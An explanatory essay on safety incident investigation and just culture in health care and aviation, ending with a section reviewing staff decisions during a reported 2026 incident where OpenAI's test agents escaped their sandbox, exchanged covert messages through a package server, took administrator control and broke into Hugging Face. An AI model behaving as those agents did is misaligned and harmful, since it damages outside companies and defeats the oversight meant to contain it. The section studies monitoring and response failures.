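Investigators can adopt the language of systems without changing much else. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 investigations of serious incidents from 56 Australian health services in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* In almost all of the reports, the investigators claimed to take a systems approach, but 47 per cent of the contributing factors concerned people, 19 per cent concerned the organisation and 2 per cent concerned factors outside it. Thirty-two investigations identified only factors about people, and another 70 identified no contributing factors.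 The 47 per cent includes communication within teams and the patient's own condition, so it doesn't measure blame, but it does suggest that many investigators focused on the people and events closest to the incident.

### Stronger recommendations

Researchers usually grade a recommendation as stronger the less it depends on people changing their behaviour. Training is weak because staff forget it or leave. A standard form for handing over patients is stronger, and a change to equipment or software that prevents the mistake is stronger still. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), a review of local health care investigations, found that less than 7 per cent of recommendations might count as strong.

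Poor training could explain this, since many hospital investigators are clinicians with little background in safety science. If so, England's national investigation body should do much better, because it employs specialists, is independent of the hospitals and uses systems methods. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 of its recommendations from reports published in 2021 and 2022 and rated none of them strong.

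| Investigations | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Australian health services (Bowditch and colleagues) | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| One English trust, root cause analysis (Challinor and colleagues) | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| The same trust, systems-based | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| England's national body (Peerally and colleagues) | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The Australian figures look better partly because of the grading. Bowditch and colleagues counted a review of an existing policy as medium, while Challinor and colleagues put policy updates in the lowest grade. The two rows from the English trust were graded on the same scale, and they show no improvement. The seven newer reports contained more than twice as many recommendations, but the number of weak ones rose from 47 to 121, and the number of stronger ones only from 10 to 15. The fall in the share of stronger recommendations could easily be due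 to chance.

Peerally and colleagues also held focus groups with 12 of the national body's investigators and interviewed 11 senior people at organisations that received its recommendations. The investigators could not force anyone to act, so they consulted the recipients before publishing. One investigator said they "had to soften" recommendations because recipients called them unachievable. The recipients complained that the recommendations came without costs or a business case, and that too many other bodies were also sending them recommendations. National recommendations may reasonably concern policy and leave hospitals to make the physical changes, but the study did not follow what hospitals did.

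Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel had found similar pressures when they interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. The available remedies therefore influenced the analysis that was supposed to determine which remedies to use.

This may explain why the field evidence is weaker than the experiments. In the studies by Morris and colleagues and by Heraghty and colleagues, the framing of an accident affected which remedies participants favoured, but the participants didn't have to persuade a hospital to pay for them.

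### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

Safety scientists also disagree about which model of accidents investigators should use. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organisation has several defences against a hazard, like slices of cheese in a row. Each slice has holes. Some are unsafe acts by front-line workers, and others are latent conditions, such as poor maintenance, that may have existed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up and let the hazard through.

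Several imperfect defences can give very good protection if they fail independently. If each of three defences is down on 1 day in 100, all three will be down together on 1 day in a million. But if a shared fault disables all three on 1 day in 1,000, they will all be down about a thousand times as often. The Royal Majesty's officers were exposed to this kind of shared fault because their apparent checks all relied on one GPS receiver.

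Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that Reason merely "reinvented the domino model", which dates from the 1930s and describes an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. She also objects that Reason's model assumes a root cause and puts too much emphasis on human error. Her approach treats accidents as failures of control. Investigators work out which people and devices should control a hazard, what actions they can take and what feedback they get, and then identify where control was inadequate.

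The strongest argument for her approach is that accidents can happen even when the parts involved work as intended. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot both worked as designed, but the autopilot could not read the receiver's mark for invalid data. An investigator who traces the feedback between the two devices should find this problem, which a search for broken defences could miss.

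In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University defends Reason. He replies that a falling domino is enough to knock down the next one, while a hole in one defence normally leads to nothing because the next defence holds. Each hole is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. He adds that latent conditions are organisational causes, so the model does not ignore them. He sees nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and considers it very similar to Reason's.

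Hopkins is right about the dominoes, and the Grayrigg comparison supports him because the method based on Reason's work did cover the wider system. Leveson's approach still seems better at pointing investigators to the connections between parts.

Leveson also thinks engineering analysis should lead, because safety should depend more on the design of the system than on people's ability to adapt. The shortage of strong recommendations is a good argument for her view. A sympathetic account of why a nurse acted as she did does little for the next patient if it leads only to a revised policy. But engineers also need to know how people understand their equipment. In the infusion case, interviews with the anaesthesia team helped show why a device that had worked as designed, according to its manufacturer, still misled them.

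Dekker objects that the Swiss cheese model treats accidents as the linear result of identifiable failures. In his view, disasters can grow out of small, ordinary adjustments that nobody would have called failures at the time. This objection is serious because people often recognise a "hole" only after an accident. Hopkins answers that the model looks for the causes of errors, including mundane ones such as a poorly lit dial. He also rejects the argument that looking back is of little use because nobody can predict the future from the past. Investigators can identify a change in conditions that would have prevented an accident without being able to predict another.

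Hopkins goes further and calls hindsight "a virtue, not a vice" when the purpose is prevention, because it shows investigators things that the people involved could not know. He thinks hindsight bias is a problem mainly when people use an investigation to assign blame. He is right that hindsight helps prevention, since nobody could have fixed the Royal Majesty's autopilot without learning what had happened. But the bias can also mislead investigators who don't want to blame anyone. An investigator who overestimates how clear an alarm was may recommend retraining the operators when the real problem is 202 false alarms for every genuine one.

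### Fewer accidents

Bowditch and colleagues report little evidence that investigating incidents in health care reduces harm to patients. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of English practice before the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, describes limited progress over 20 years. That limited progress is weak evidence against second stories, because few of the investigations in that period seem to have produced them.

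There seems to be no published comparison showing whether PSIRF has reduced serious harm. The evaluations so far concern how hospitals have adopted it. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025 by England's national investigation body, by then called HSSIB, found that staff welcomed the change but that support varied widely. Some investigators had attended training in their own time, and others still relied on written statements because they were too busy to interview people. The Response Study, a national evaluation planned to run from May 2022 to May 2026, surveyed NHS organisations in late 2023 and again in mid-2025 about how they were putting the framework into practice, according to its *Work Package 3*.

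Staff opinions are weak evidence of whether investigations make systems safer. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health workers in Australia and elsewhere, two thirds of survey responses agreed that actions taken after investigations prevent similar incidents, but many reviewers were despondent in interviews about how ineffectively organisations carried out their recommendations.

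Serious accidents are too rare for one hospital to tell whether a new method works. Suppose a hospital has four serious accidents a year and the new method prevents a quarter of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need 55 years of records from before the change, covering about 220 accidents, and another 55 years from after it. Fifty-five similar hospitals could provide the same amount of data in two years. England has enough hospitals for this, but it made PSIRF mandatory for all NHS trusts at the same time, which left no comparison group. Introducing it in randomly chosen trusts first would have made a real test possible.

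Even large incident counts can be misleading if the new method changes what people report. For example, if staff report half of 1,000 harmful incidents a year, the hospital records 500. If protection from punishment then raises the share reported to 70 per cent while the true number falls to 800, the hospital records 560. Recorded harm rises by 12 per cent even though actual harm has fallen by a fifth. The number of investigations is no better as a measure of safety. At the trust that Challinor and colleagues studied, comprehensive investigations fell from 28 in the earlier year to 7 in the later one, largely because the new rules let the trust choose which incidents to investigate.

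Organisations also tend to make several changes at once. *PSIRF in the independent sector*, from IHPN, a trade body for private health care providers, describes a project in which inpatient falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But staff reviewed every fall and introduced several measures together, and there was no comparison group. If the project began because the first year was unusually bad, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

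Critics outside Reason's camp object more broadly to the newer schools. Dominic Cooper's *The emperor has no clothes* (2022) criticises Safety-II, Hollnagel's programme of learning from work that goes well, for lacking evidence that it improves safety. Its supporters can fairly reply that root cause analysis has no good record either. That is a reason to test both before telling hospitals that the new approach will prevent more deaths.

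Some remedies have clearly worked, such as the redesigned cockpit controls that virtually eliminated the errors Chapanis and Fitts had studied. They show that changing equipment can make people safer, but not that one method of investigation finds such changes more often than another. The best supported of the three claims is that investigators who look for a second story find different causes, provided they actually look for one and don't just claim to. The evidence that these investigators make stronger recommendations is weak, and nobody has yet shown that they prevent more accidents.

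## Whether explaining an action excuses it

A second story can show a hospital what to change. But the patient's family and the nurse's employer usually also want to know whether the nurse was to blame, and explaining her action doesn't settle that.

### Explaining, justifying and excusing

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, and the overdose harms the patient. The explanation is that the decimal point on the keypad is easy to miss and she was looking after twice the usual number of patients.

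To justify an action is to claim that it was right. The nurse can't justify setting the pump to the wrong rate, but she might justify skipping the usual check by a second nurse if the patient was deteriorating and waiting would have been more dangerous. To excuse an action is to admit that it was wrong but deny that the person deserves all the blame for it, or any. As an excuse, the nurse could say that nobody had trained her on this model of pump. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew this distinction in his lecture *A Plea for Excuses* (1956).

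An explanation can be complete without excusing anything. If the nurse mistyped the rate because she was watching a football match on her phone, that explains the overdose at least as well as the keypad does, and few people would accept it as an excuse.

Local rationality by itself can explain an action but not excuse it. It takes a person's knowledge, attention and goals as given, whereas an excuse depends on whether the person should have known more, paid more attention or wanted something else. The nurse with the phone acted sensibly given that she wanted to see the match. Excusing her requires a further claim about what it was fair to expect of her, such as that a careful nurse with the same training and workload could easily have mistyped the rate too. An investigator can test part of that claim by counting how often other nurses mistype rates, but how much care a hospital may demand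 is a moral or legal judgement.

### Honest mistakes and the line

Many safety researchers want organisations to stop punishing honest mistakes, partly because punishment may not prevent them. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation safety network, quotes both sides. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code holds that the threat of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". Robinson and Grall reply that someone who is unaware of a risk is arguably "neither blameworthy nor deterrable". Their reply works better for slips than for neglected checks, because a threat won't stop someone from accidentally hitting the wrong key but might well persuade a nurse to put her phone away.

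The other reason is that investigators need people to talk. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors but don't keep them from making errors.

In a foreword to the aviation guide, James Reason calls the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s a clear improvement on the punitive cultures before it. But he thinks that under it, organisations failed to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things, and had no way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He prefers a just culture, in which an organisation punishes some conduct but not honest mistakes, and has rules for telling them apart. He says aviation organisations that have tried this judge only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

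GAIN takes its categories of unsafe conduct from David Marx, who wrote an early primer on just culture for hospital executives. Applied to the nurse, they look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Doing the wrong thing without meaning to | Her finger misses the decimal point |
| Negligence | Failing to recognise a risk that a reasonable person would have recognised | It doesn't occur to her to check the display |
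| Recklessness | Knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk | She suspects that she mistyped the rate and leaves anyway |
| Intentional violation | Foreseeing the result and going ahead | She sets the high rate knowing what it will do |

Under the policy the guide recommends, an employer disciplines people for recklessness and intentional violations but not for error or ordinary negligence. Criminal courts can also punish serious negligence, so a nurse may be safe from discipline under her hospital's rules and still be guilty of a crime.

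Reason devised a decision tree for judging whether a person is to blame for a particular act. Investigators using it ask whether the person intended harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, knowingly broke workable rules, or had a history of unsafe acts. They also apply the substitution test, asking whether someone else with the same motivation, competence and qualifications could have made the same error in similar circumstances. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who kept two drugs side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One paralysed the patient and the other reversed the paralysis. Near the end of an operation, he gave a second dose of the first drug by mistake. The patient was unharmed. His colleagues told him that they had made the same mistake, so he easily passes the substitution test. The remedy is to store the vials apart.

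The result can depend on how the assessor words the question. Suppose nurses mistype an infusion rate once in 1,000 times (an invented figure). If an assessor asks other nurses whether they would have acted differently, they can truthfully say yes, because they would have typed the right number the other 999 times. If asked whether they could be sure of never making a similar mistake, they have to say no. The first question makes an ordinary slip look culpable, and the second would clear almost anyone. GAIN's guide recommends both. As with the van driver who kept reversing into things, it would be better to find out whether this person makes the error more often than comparable people do.

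### Who draws the line

Dekker thinks this approach is mistaken from the start because people decide afterwards that an act was culpable, rather than uncovering culpability in the act through careful questioning. In his view, each question on the decision tree requires another judgement, such as how much skill is "reasonable" or whether a procedure was workable.

Dekker gives the example of a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand and faced manslaughter charges after three patients died during or soon after his operations. A professional college had found that he managed seven cases incompetently. Dekker points out that the deaths could also be seen as a failure to prepare foreign doctors for local practice, a failure to test surgeons' skills regularly, or the result of the hospital giving him medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors. Each description suggests a different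 remedy, and prosecuting the surgeon puts one description ahead of the others.

He concludes that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. A regulator with the power to prosecute may want to distract attention from its own poor oversight, and a profession's disciplinary board may sacrifice a member to keep outsiders away. He advises organisations to have someone other than the person's direct manager handle an incident first, and to involve colleagues who know the work.

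He is right about these conflicts of interest, but whoever draws the line still needs reasons for where they put it. A panel of respected surgeons would have to decide what counts as recklessness, much as a jury would. The alternative descriptions of the New Zealand deaths also don't settle the urgent question of whether the surgeon should operate the following week.

In a later edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker contrasts retributive with restorative accountability. In a retributive process, people ask which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be. In a restorative process, they ask who has been hurt, what those people need and whose job it is to meet those needs. In the infusion pump case, the nurse might owe the family an honest account, and the hospital might owe the family compensation and the nurse support. Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) reported that the restorative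 approach included more of the people affected and improved the experience of the staff involved and the quality of recommendations. These results are useful, but they come from the approach's advocates and do not show that it prevents accidents.

### Penalties for ignoring clear rules

Two leaders of the American patient safety movement, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Wachter accepted that "no blame" was the right response to innocent slips, which he thought made up most errors, but he objected to applying it to hand-washing. MDedge, a medical news site, reported his complaint that staff washed their hands only about half as often as they should and faced no penalties. He told Today's Hospitalist, in *Is it time to put no blame in the corner*, that after enough education nobody could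 still call the failure to wash hands a problem with "the system".

Infections that patients caught during treatment killed an estimated 100,000 people a year in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2009). Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for clinicians who repeatedly ignored hand-washing and other established rules. PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* says that most of these penalties involved suspending the clinicians' right to treat patients.

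Their example shows a weakness in the substitution test, which is that common practice can make an action understandable without making it acceptable. A doctor who skips hand-washing could easily pass the test, since an equally competent colleague would skip it half the time.

The proposal also avoids two problems with punishing people after accidents. The penalty does not depend on whether a patient fell ill, so outcome bias is unlikely to affect it. Observers can count the omissions, so doctors don't need to report themselves. But a 50 per cent hand-washing rate could partly reflect badly placed sinks or too little time between patients. Hospitals should fix those problems first, and compare wards to see whether people wash their hands more when it is easy. Wachter (2009), in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules*, predicted that a better balance between "no blame" and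 accountability would save lives, which is plausible but needs testing. *In the Literature* (2011), an article in a medical ethics journal, contrasts the proposal with the surgeon Atul Gawande's preference for holding the whole team accountable, which doctors may find easier to accept.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She had a prescription for Versed, a sedative, to calm her before a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet. The cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, so her search did not find it. Vaught used an override that unlocked many more medicines, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles and stops a patient from breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left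 her to be scanned. Murphey was brain-dead by the time staff discovered the mistake.

In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). The judge gave her three years' probation and agreed to wipe the conviction from her record if she completed probation.

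Prosecutors called the override reckless. But Vaught told the state nursing board that she and her colleagues used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to do so to get around delays. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), a statement from an American medication safety institute, says that various nurses had given Murphey almost two dozen medicines by override in the days before her death. A hospital official testified that the technical problems with the cabinets had ended weeks earlier. That testimony weakens the case that Vaught needed the override, but it hardly weakens the evidence that overrides were routine. She therefore seems to have a good excuse for using one.

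Vaught's failure to read the label is harder to excuse. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vecuronium is also a powder that has to be dissolved, whereas Versed is a liquid. According to ISMP, Vaught thought about the powder and concluded that the hospital had bought a substitute because of a shortage. This is a typical case of fixation. Once she believed she was holding Versed, she could explain away or overlook each later warning, so prosecutors were wrong to treat the missed warnings as separate failures. But reading the label is meant to catch this kind of false belief. Vaught told the nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted" and had not double-checked despite several opportunities, although she was judging herself with hindsight.

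ISMP argues that the nurse was not reckless, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and she probably never saw one. It uses a common version of just culture in which managers console people for errors, coach them about risky habits and punish only recklessness. By that standard, managers should have consoled her for picking the wrong drug and coached her about the habits that led to it. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* replies that she had bypassed established safety mechanisms, so her conduct was "at-risk" or "reckless" and just culture could not protect her from prosecution.

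The jury's acquittal on the recklessness charge fits ISMP's reading. But the jury convicted the nurse of criminal negligence, a kind of conduct that the law punishes and just culture usually does not, so the verdict can be legally correct and still be bad policy. To judge how negligent she was, it would help to know how often nurses who pick up the wrong vial notice before injecting it. ISMP had received reports of very similar errors elsewhere, including one that began with a search for "VE". These reports show that other nurses can make the mistake, but not how many catch it in time.

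ISMP also accuses the prosecutors of outcome bias, because they would not have charged her if the patient had survived. But every homicide charge requires a death, so this is a better argument against handling medical errors under homicide law than against these prosecutors.

The way the hospital was treated strengthens Dekker's question about who draws the line. Vanderbilt fired Vaught within days. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, the hospital did not report the error to regulators, which the law required, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The facts came out months later through an anonymous tip. The state health department concluded that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but it disciplined only Vaught, and only she faced charges.

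### When lenience leaves patients in danger

Hospitals can also be too lenient. In early 2012, at a hospital in Plano, Texas, the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch left one patient unable to move his arms and legs, and another died after he operated on her. Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (ProPublica, 2018) recounts that the hospital let him resign and did not report him to the national database that other hospitals check. In July 2012 he operated at a hospital in Dallas, where one patient died and another, Mary Efurd, suffered lasting injuries. The Texas Medical Board did not suspend his licence until June 2013. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

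The Plano hospital seems to have wanted to avoid a legal fight, so this was not a failure of just culture. But a sympathetic review would have done as much damage if the reviewers had listened to his reasons and then let him carry on.

To avoid this mistake, a hospital should decide whether someone is safe to practise separately from whether he deserves punishment. If a surgeon's results are far worse than his colleagues', it can stop him from operating before anyone knows whether the cause is carelessness, illness or poor training. Denmark's air traffic service works this way. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that the service may retrain a controller, limit the positions he works or remove his certification, but never as a penalty for something he reported.

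### What victims are owed

The dead patient's family may care about things that a safety investigation leaves out. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that at Vaught's sentencing, Murphey's son said his mother was forgiving and would not have wanted the nurse to go to prison, but his father wanted "the maximum sentence". It also reports that his father visited her grave three or four times a week.

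Members of a family can disagree, so their wishes cannot decide the penalty, but they have a strong claim to a truthful account, an acknowledgement from those responsible, and a say in what happens next. A report that mentions only staffing and software may seem to them like a denial that anyone did anything to the patient. A good second story can avoid this by stating plainly that a nurse injected the wrong drug and did not read the label. Vanderbilt's settlement with the family barred them from discussing the death in public.

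Some victims also want a public judgement that someone wronged them. Restorative meetings can meet part of this need if the person responsible admits what happened, but they offer little when the person denies it or meant harm. Vaught apologised to the Murpheys in court, more than four years after the death. The threat of prosecution makes early apologies risky. At her trial, prosecutors played a recording in which she told investigators she had "probably just killed a patient".

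### Keeping testimony out of court

In aviation, different people investigate an accident's causes and who is to blame for it. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation. It also protects records such as cockpit recordings and witness statements. Authorities may not release them for other purposes unless a designated body decides that disclosure matters more than the damage it may do to this and future investigations. Police can still gather their own evidence, and a court can still try a pilot.

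Countries have not always kept safety investigations separate from prosecutions. After an airliner crashed near Palmerston North, New Zealand, in 1995, killing four people, accident investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, who had charged the pilots with manslaughter and wanted to use it in court. Dekker recounts that other pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, until the country changed its law.

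England adopted a similar arrangement for health care in the Health and Care Act 2022. The national investigation body, HSSIB, may not normally disclose what people tell it, and unauthorised disclosure is an offence. Exceptions include cases of serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, someone who wants the material can ask the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the effect on future investigations. But HSSIB investigates only a small number of problems, and a nurse who talks to her own hospital's investigators does not have this protection.

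### Reporting under protection

Denmark provides the best-known evidence that protection makes people more willing to report. A law that took effect in August 2001 made it an offence for pilots, controllers and mechanics not to report safety problems. People who reported within 72 hours received immunity from prosecution and discipline, and anyone who revealed their identity could be punished. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. A hospital law with the same exceptions would not have protected Vaught, because her error killed someone.

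According to GAIN, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But the 15 earlier reports were all about losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, and reports of those rose only about threefold, to between 40 and 50. Most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had not been reporting before. Pilots had previously filed reports of operational problems without protection, and these rose by more than 75 per cent, according to the Danish government's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

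Since the law introduced protection and compulsion together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Compulsion alone would probably have done less, because an authority can't easily punish people for hiding events that it never hears about. The reports revealed many situations in which a plane or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on them. The published figures don't show whether accidents fell.

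The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines plane at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The judges found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reports that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a trial can discourage reporting even when it ends without a penalty.

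Legal protection for reports can harm people outside the organisation. Dekker acknowledges that keeping reports from prosecutors can also keep them from patients and families who have no wish to punish anyone. An organisation might also hide its own failures by putting embarrassing maintenance records or staffing figures into a protected file. Vanderbilt kept Murphey's death quiet without a confidentiality law, which suggests that organisations would be tempted to misuse a broad one.

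The argument for protecting what people say about their own mistakes is that they might otherwise say nothing. That argument does not cover a drug cabinet's log or a hospital's staffing records, which exist whether or not anyone feels safe to talk. A well-drafted law would protect the nurse's statement, leave the log available to the family and the police, and require the hospital to publish the investigators' findings.

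## Reviewing decisions made by staff at AI companies

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company's staff handled a warning. In August 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed report on an incident in which its models broke into another company's computers. Most of the report concerns the models, but it also gives dates for several decisions that staff made before and after the attack, which is enough to begin a second story about those decisions.

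### The Hugging Face incident in outline

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model the company never meant to release. The models ran as AI agents, which means they used tools such as a command line to work through a task over many steps. OpenAI kept them in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

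The agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that nobody intended this and that the agents were trying to solve the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they reasoned.

### What staff did, by date

The human side of the incident, as OpenAI tells it, runs as follows:

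- About 26 May: An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared server for software packages. The team also sees agents using the internet when they are not allowed to.
- 27 June: A security tool reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and find that its agents are using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
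- 4 July: Late in the day, heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable.
- 5 and 6 July: After another alert, responders find signs that agents have gained administrator control of the server. They take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials, put a rebuilt server into service and report the flaw to its maker.
- 7 July: The hacking tests resume.
- 16 and 17 July: Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected.
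- 19 July: An alert about unusual activity leads responders back to ExploitGym. They begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later.
- 20 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials it has found, learns that Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and realises that both companies are probably investigating the same attack.

The first story, which is easy to write, is that staff ignored the warnings and another company suffered for it. Staff saw in May that agents were passing messages and getting online, then saw the messages again in June and let the test continue. In July the agents crashed a server, and staff patched it and restarted the tests three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gave a shorter version, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

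The dates in this account are right, but "they" refers to several groups. A team saw the messages in May, on-call staff gave the advice in June, responders repaired the server in July, and leaders were in charge of incident response throughout. OpenAI says those leaders did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July. "Ignored" is also wrong for early July, when staff worked through a holiday weekend to shut down and rebuild the server.

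### What was visible at the time

The messages began as requests for missing files. Some training tasks were impossible because they depended on a file the agent could not reach. On 12 May, one agent left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Anyone who saw it could easily have found it odd or funny rather than alarming. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that he could see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames.

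The forbidden internet access was a much clearer cue. The sandbox was meant to be isolated, so each instance meant that a control had failed, whatever happened later. OpenAI does not say which team saw it, whom they told, or whether anyone followed it up.

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, traced suspicious activity at Hugging Face back to 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, quotes him calling it a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack. When he searched, OpenAI had already named its agents as the attackers and Hugging Face as the victim. Staff in May would have had to spot the same activity without knowing either. According to OpenAI, the training run on 13 May had permission to use the internet, and it is normal for an AI agent to visit Hugging Face. Using someone else's credentials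 there was strange, but only a monitor looking for this would have caught it.

The alert on 27 June had an obvious innocent explanation. Scanning a network usually suggests an intruder, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses. That didn't explain everything the responders found, because the test gave agents no reason to run a message board or to use the package server to reach other systems. But the responders probably didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, since staff didn't find signs of it until 5 July.

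27 June was a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. If fewer or less experienced people were on duty at weekends, that might help explain the advice to let the run continue, but OpenAI gives no staffing figures.

The people who repaired the server in early July seem to have seen the problem as a software flaw, and their repairs made sense on that view. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that his team had not known about the agents' covert communication at that point and had been working from a very different theory. Yet the June responders had found the message board eight days before the repair began. An investigator would want to know why that finding did not reach the people repairing the server.

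They could have learned this from the messages. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that staff deleted the messages during the clean-up. OpenAI says it preserved the server's storage. Both may be true, in which case the evidence still existed for anyone who knew to look for it.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the easiest to criticise without hindsight. That afternoon, California time, agents reached the internet again. They later got further by using a flaw in the server that nobody at OpenAI had known about, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for not knowing. But staff had just learned that agents would attack the server and could find flaws its maker had missed, so they could have suspected that agents might find another. Whether that was reason enough to wait depends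 on the drawbacks of a delay and what managers thought the agents might do next, which OpenAI doesn't explain.

OpenAI's enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July was normal for a customer at the time, although it now looks absurd because the company was asking its own victim for reassurance. Even without hindsight, OpenAI had reason to search its own logs that day, which would have taken little effort. Hugging Face had blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Few organisations were running agents capable of such an attack, and OpenAI had caught its own attacking a server less than two weeks earlier.

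### What the report leaves out

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet write a full second story. OpenAI describes its report as an account of technical lessons and says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind. It doesn't say how many alerts responders handled in an ordinary week or how many were harmless. It also doesn't describe their workload, the goals that competed with caution, or who could stop a run. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, but OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or who made the decision.

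Journalists have filled some of these gaps, mostly from anonymous sources. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, according to The Decoder. The tests ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

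The Decoder also cites an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff tried to close the gap each time. If breakouts were common, the one on 27 June would not have stood out, and patching the server in July would have been the usual response. The same history shows that people at OpenAI already knew models could escape from the sandboxes.

As part of its remedies, OpenAI is building tools to halt a test quickly across the whole company and promises to clarify who decides to pause one. Presumably, stopping tests quickly and knowing who could make that decision had both been difficult. OpenAI also says that misbehaving agents do not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, which may be the best explanation so far of what happened in June and July. A security responder would see a noisy test and a server that needed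 patching, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, might have been more worried that agents in separate tests were cooperating without being asked.

Under the most specific remedy, on-call teams are now expected to pause an activity if an automated monitor raises one of its most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test on 27 June, but the new rule makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

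How well this works depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 severe alert in 200 is real and that staff can dismiss 90% of the false ones within the half hour. They would then pause about 20 harmless runs for every dangerous one. That could be well worth it, but a manager with a deadline may start to push for exceptions.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the attack could have been prevented. By its own account, the company used hindsight to improve its searches for the behaviour seen in this incident, so the incident is a poor test of how well they would have worked beforehand. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts the monitor would have raised on uneventful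 days. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it, which is doubtful given the advice on 27 June.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

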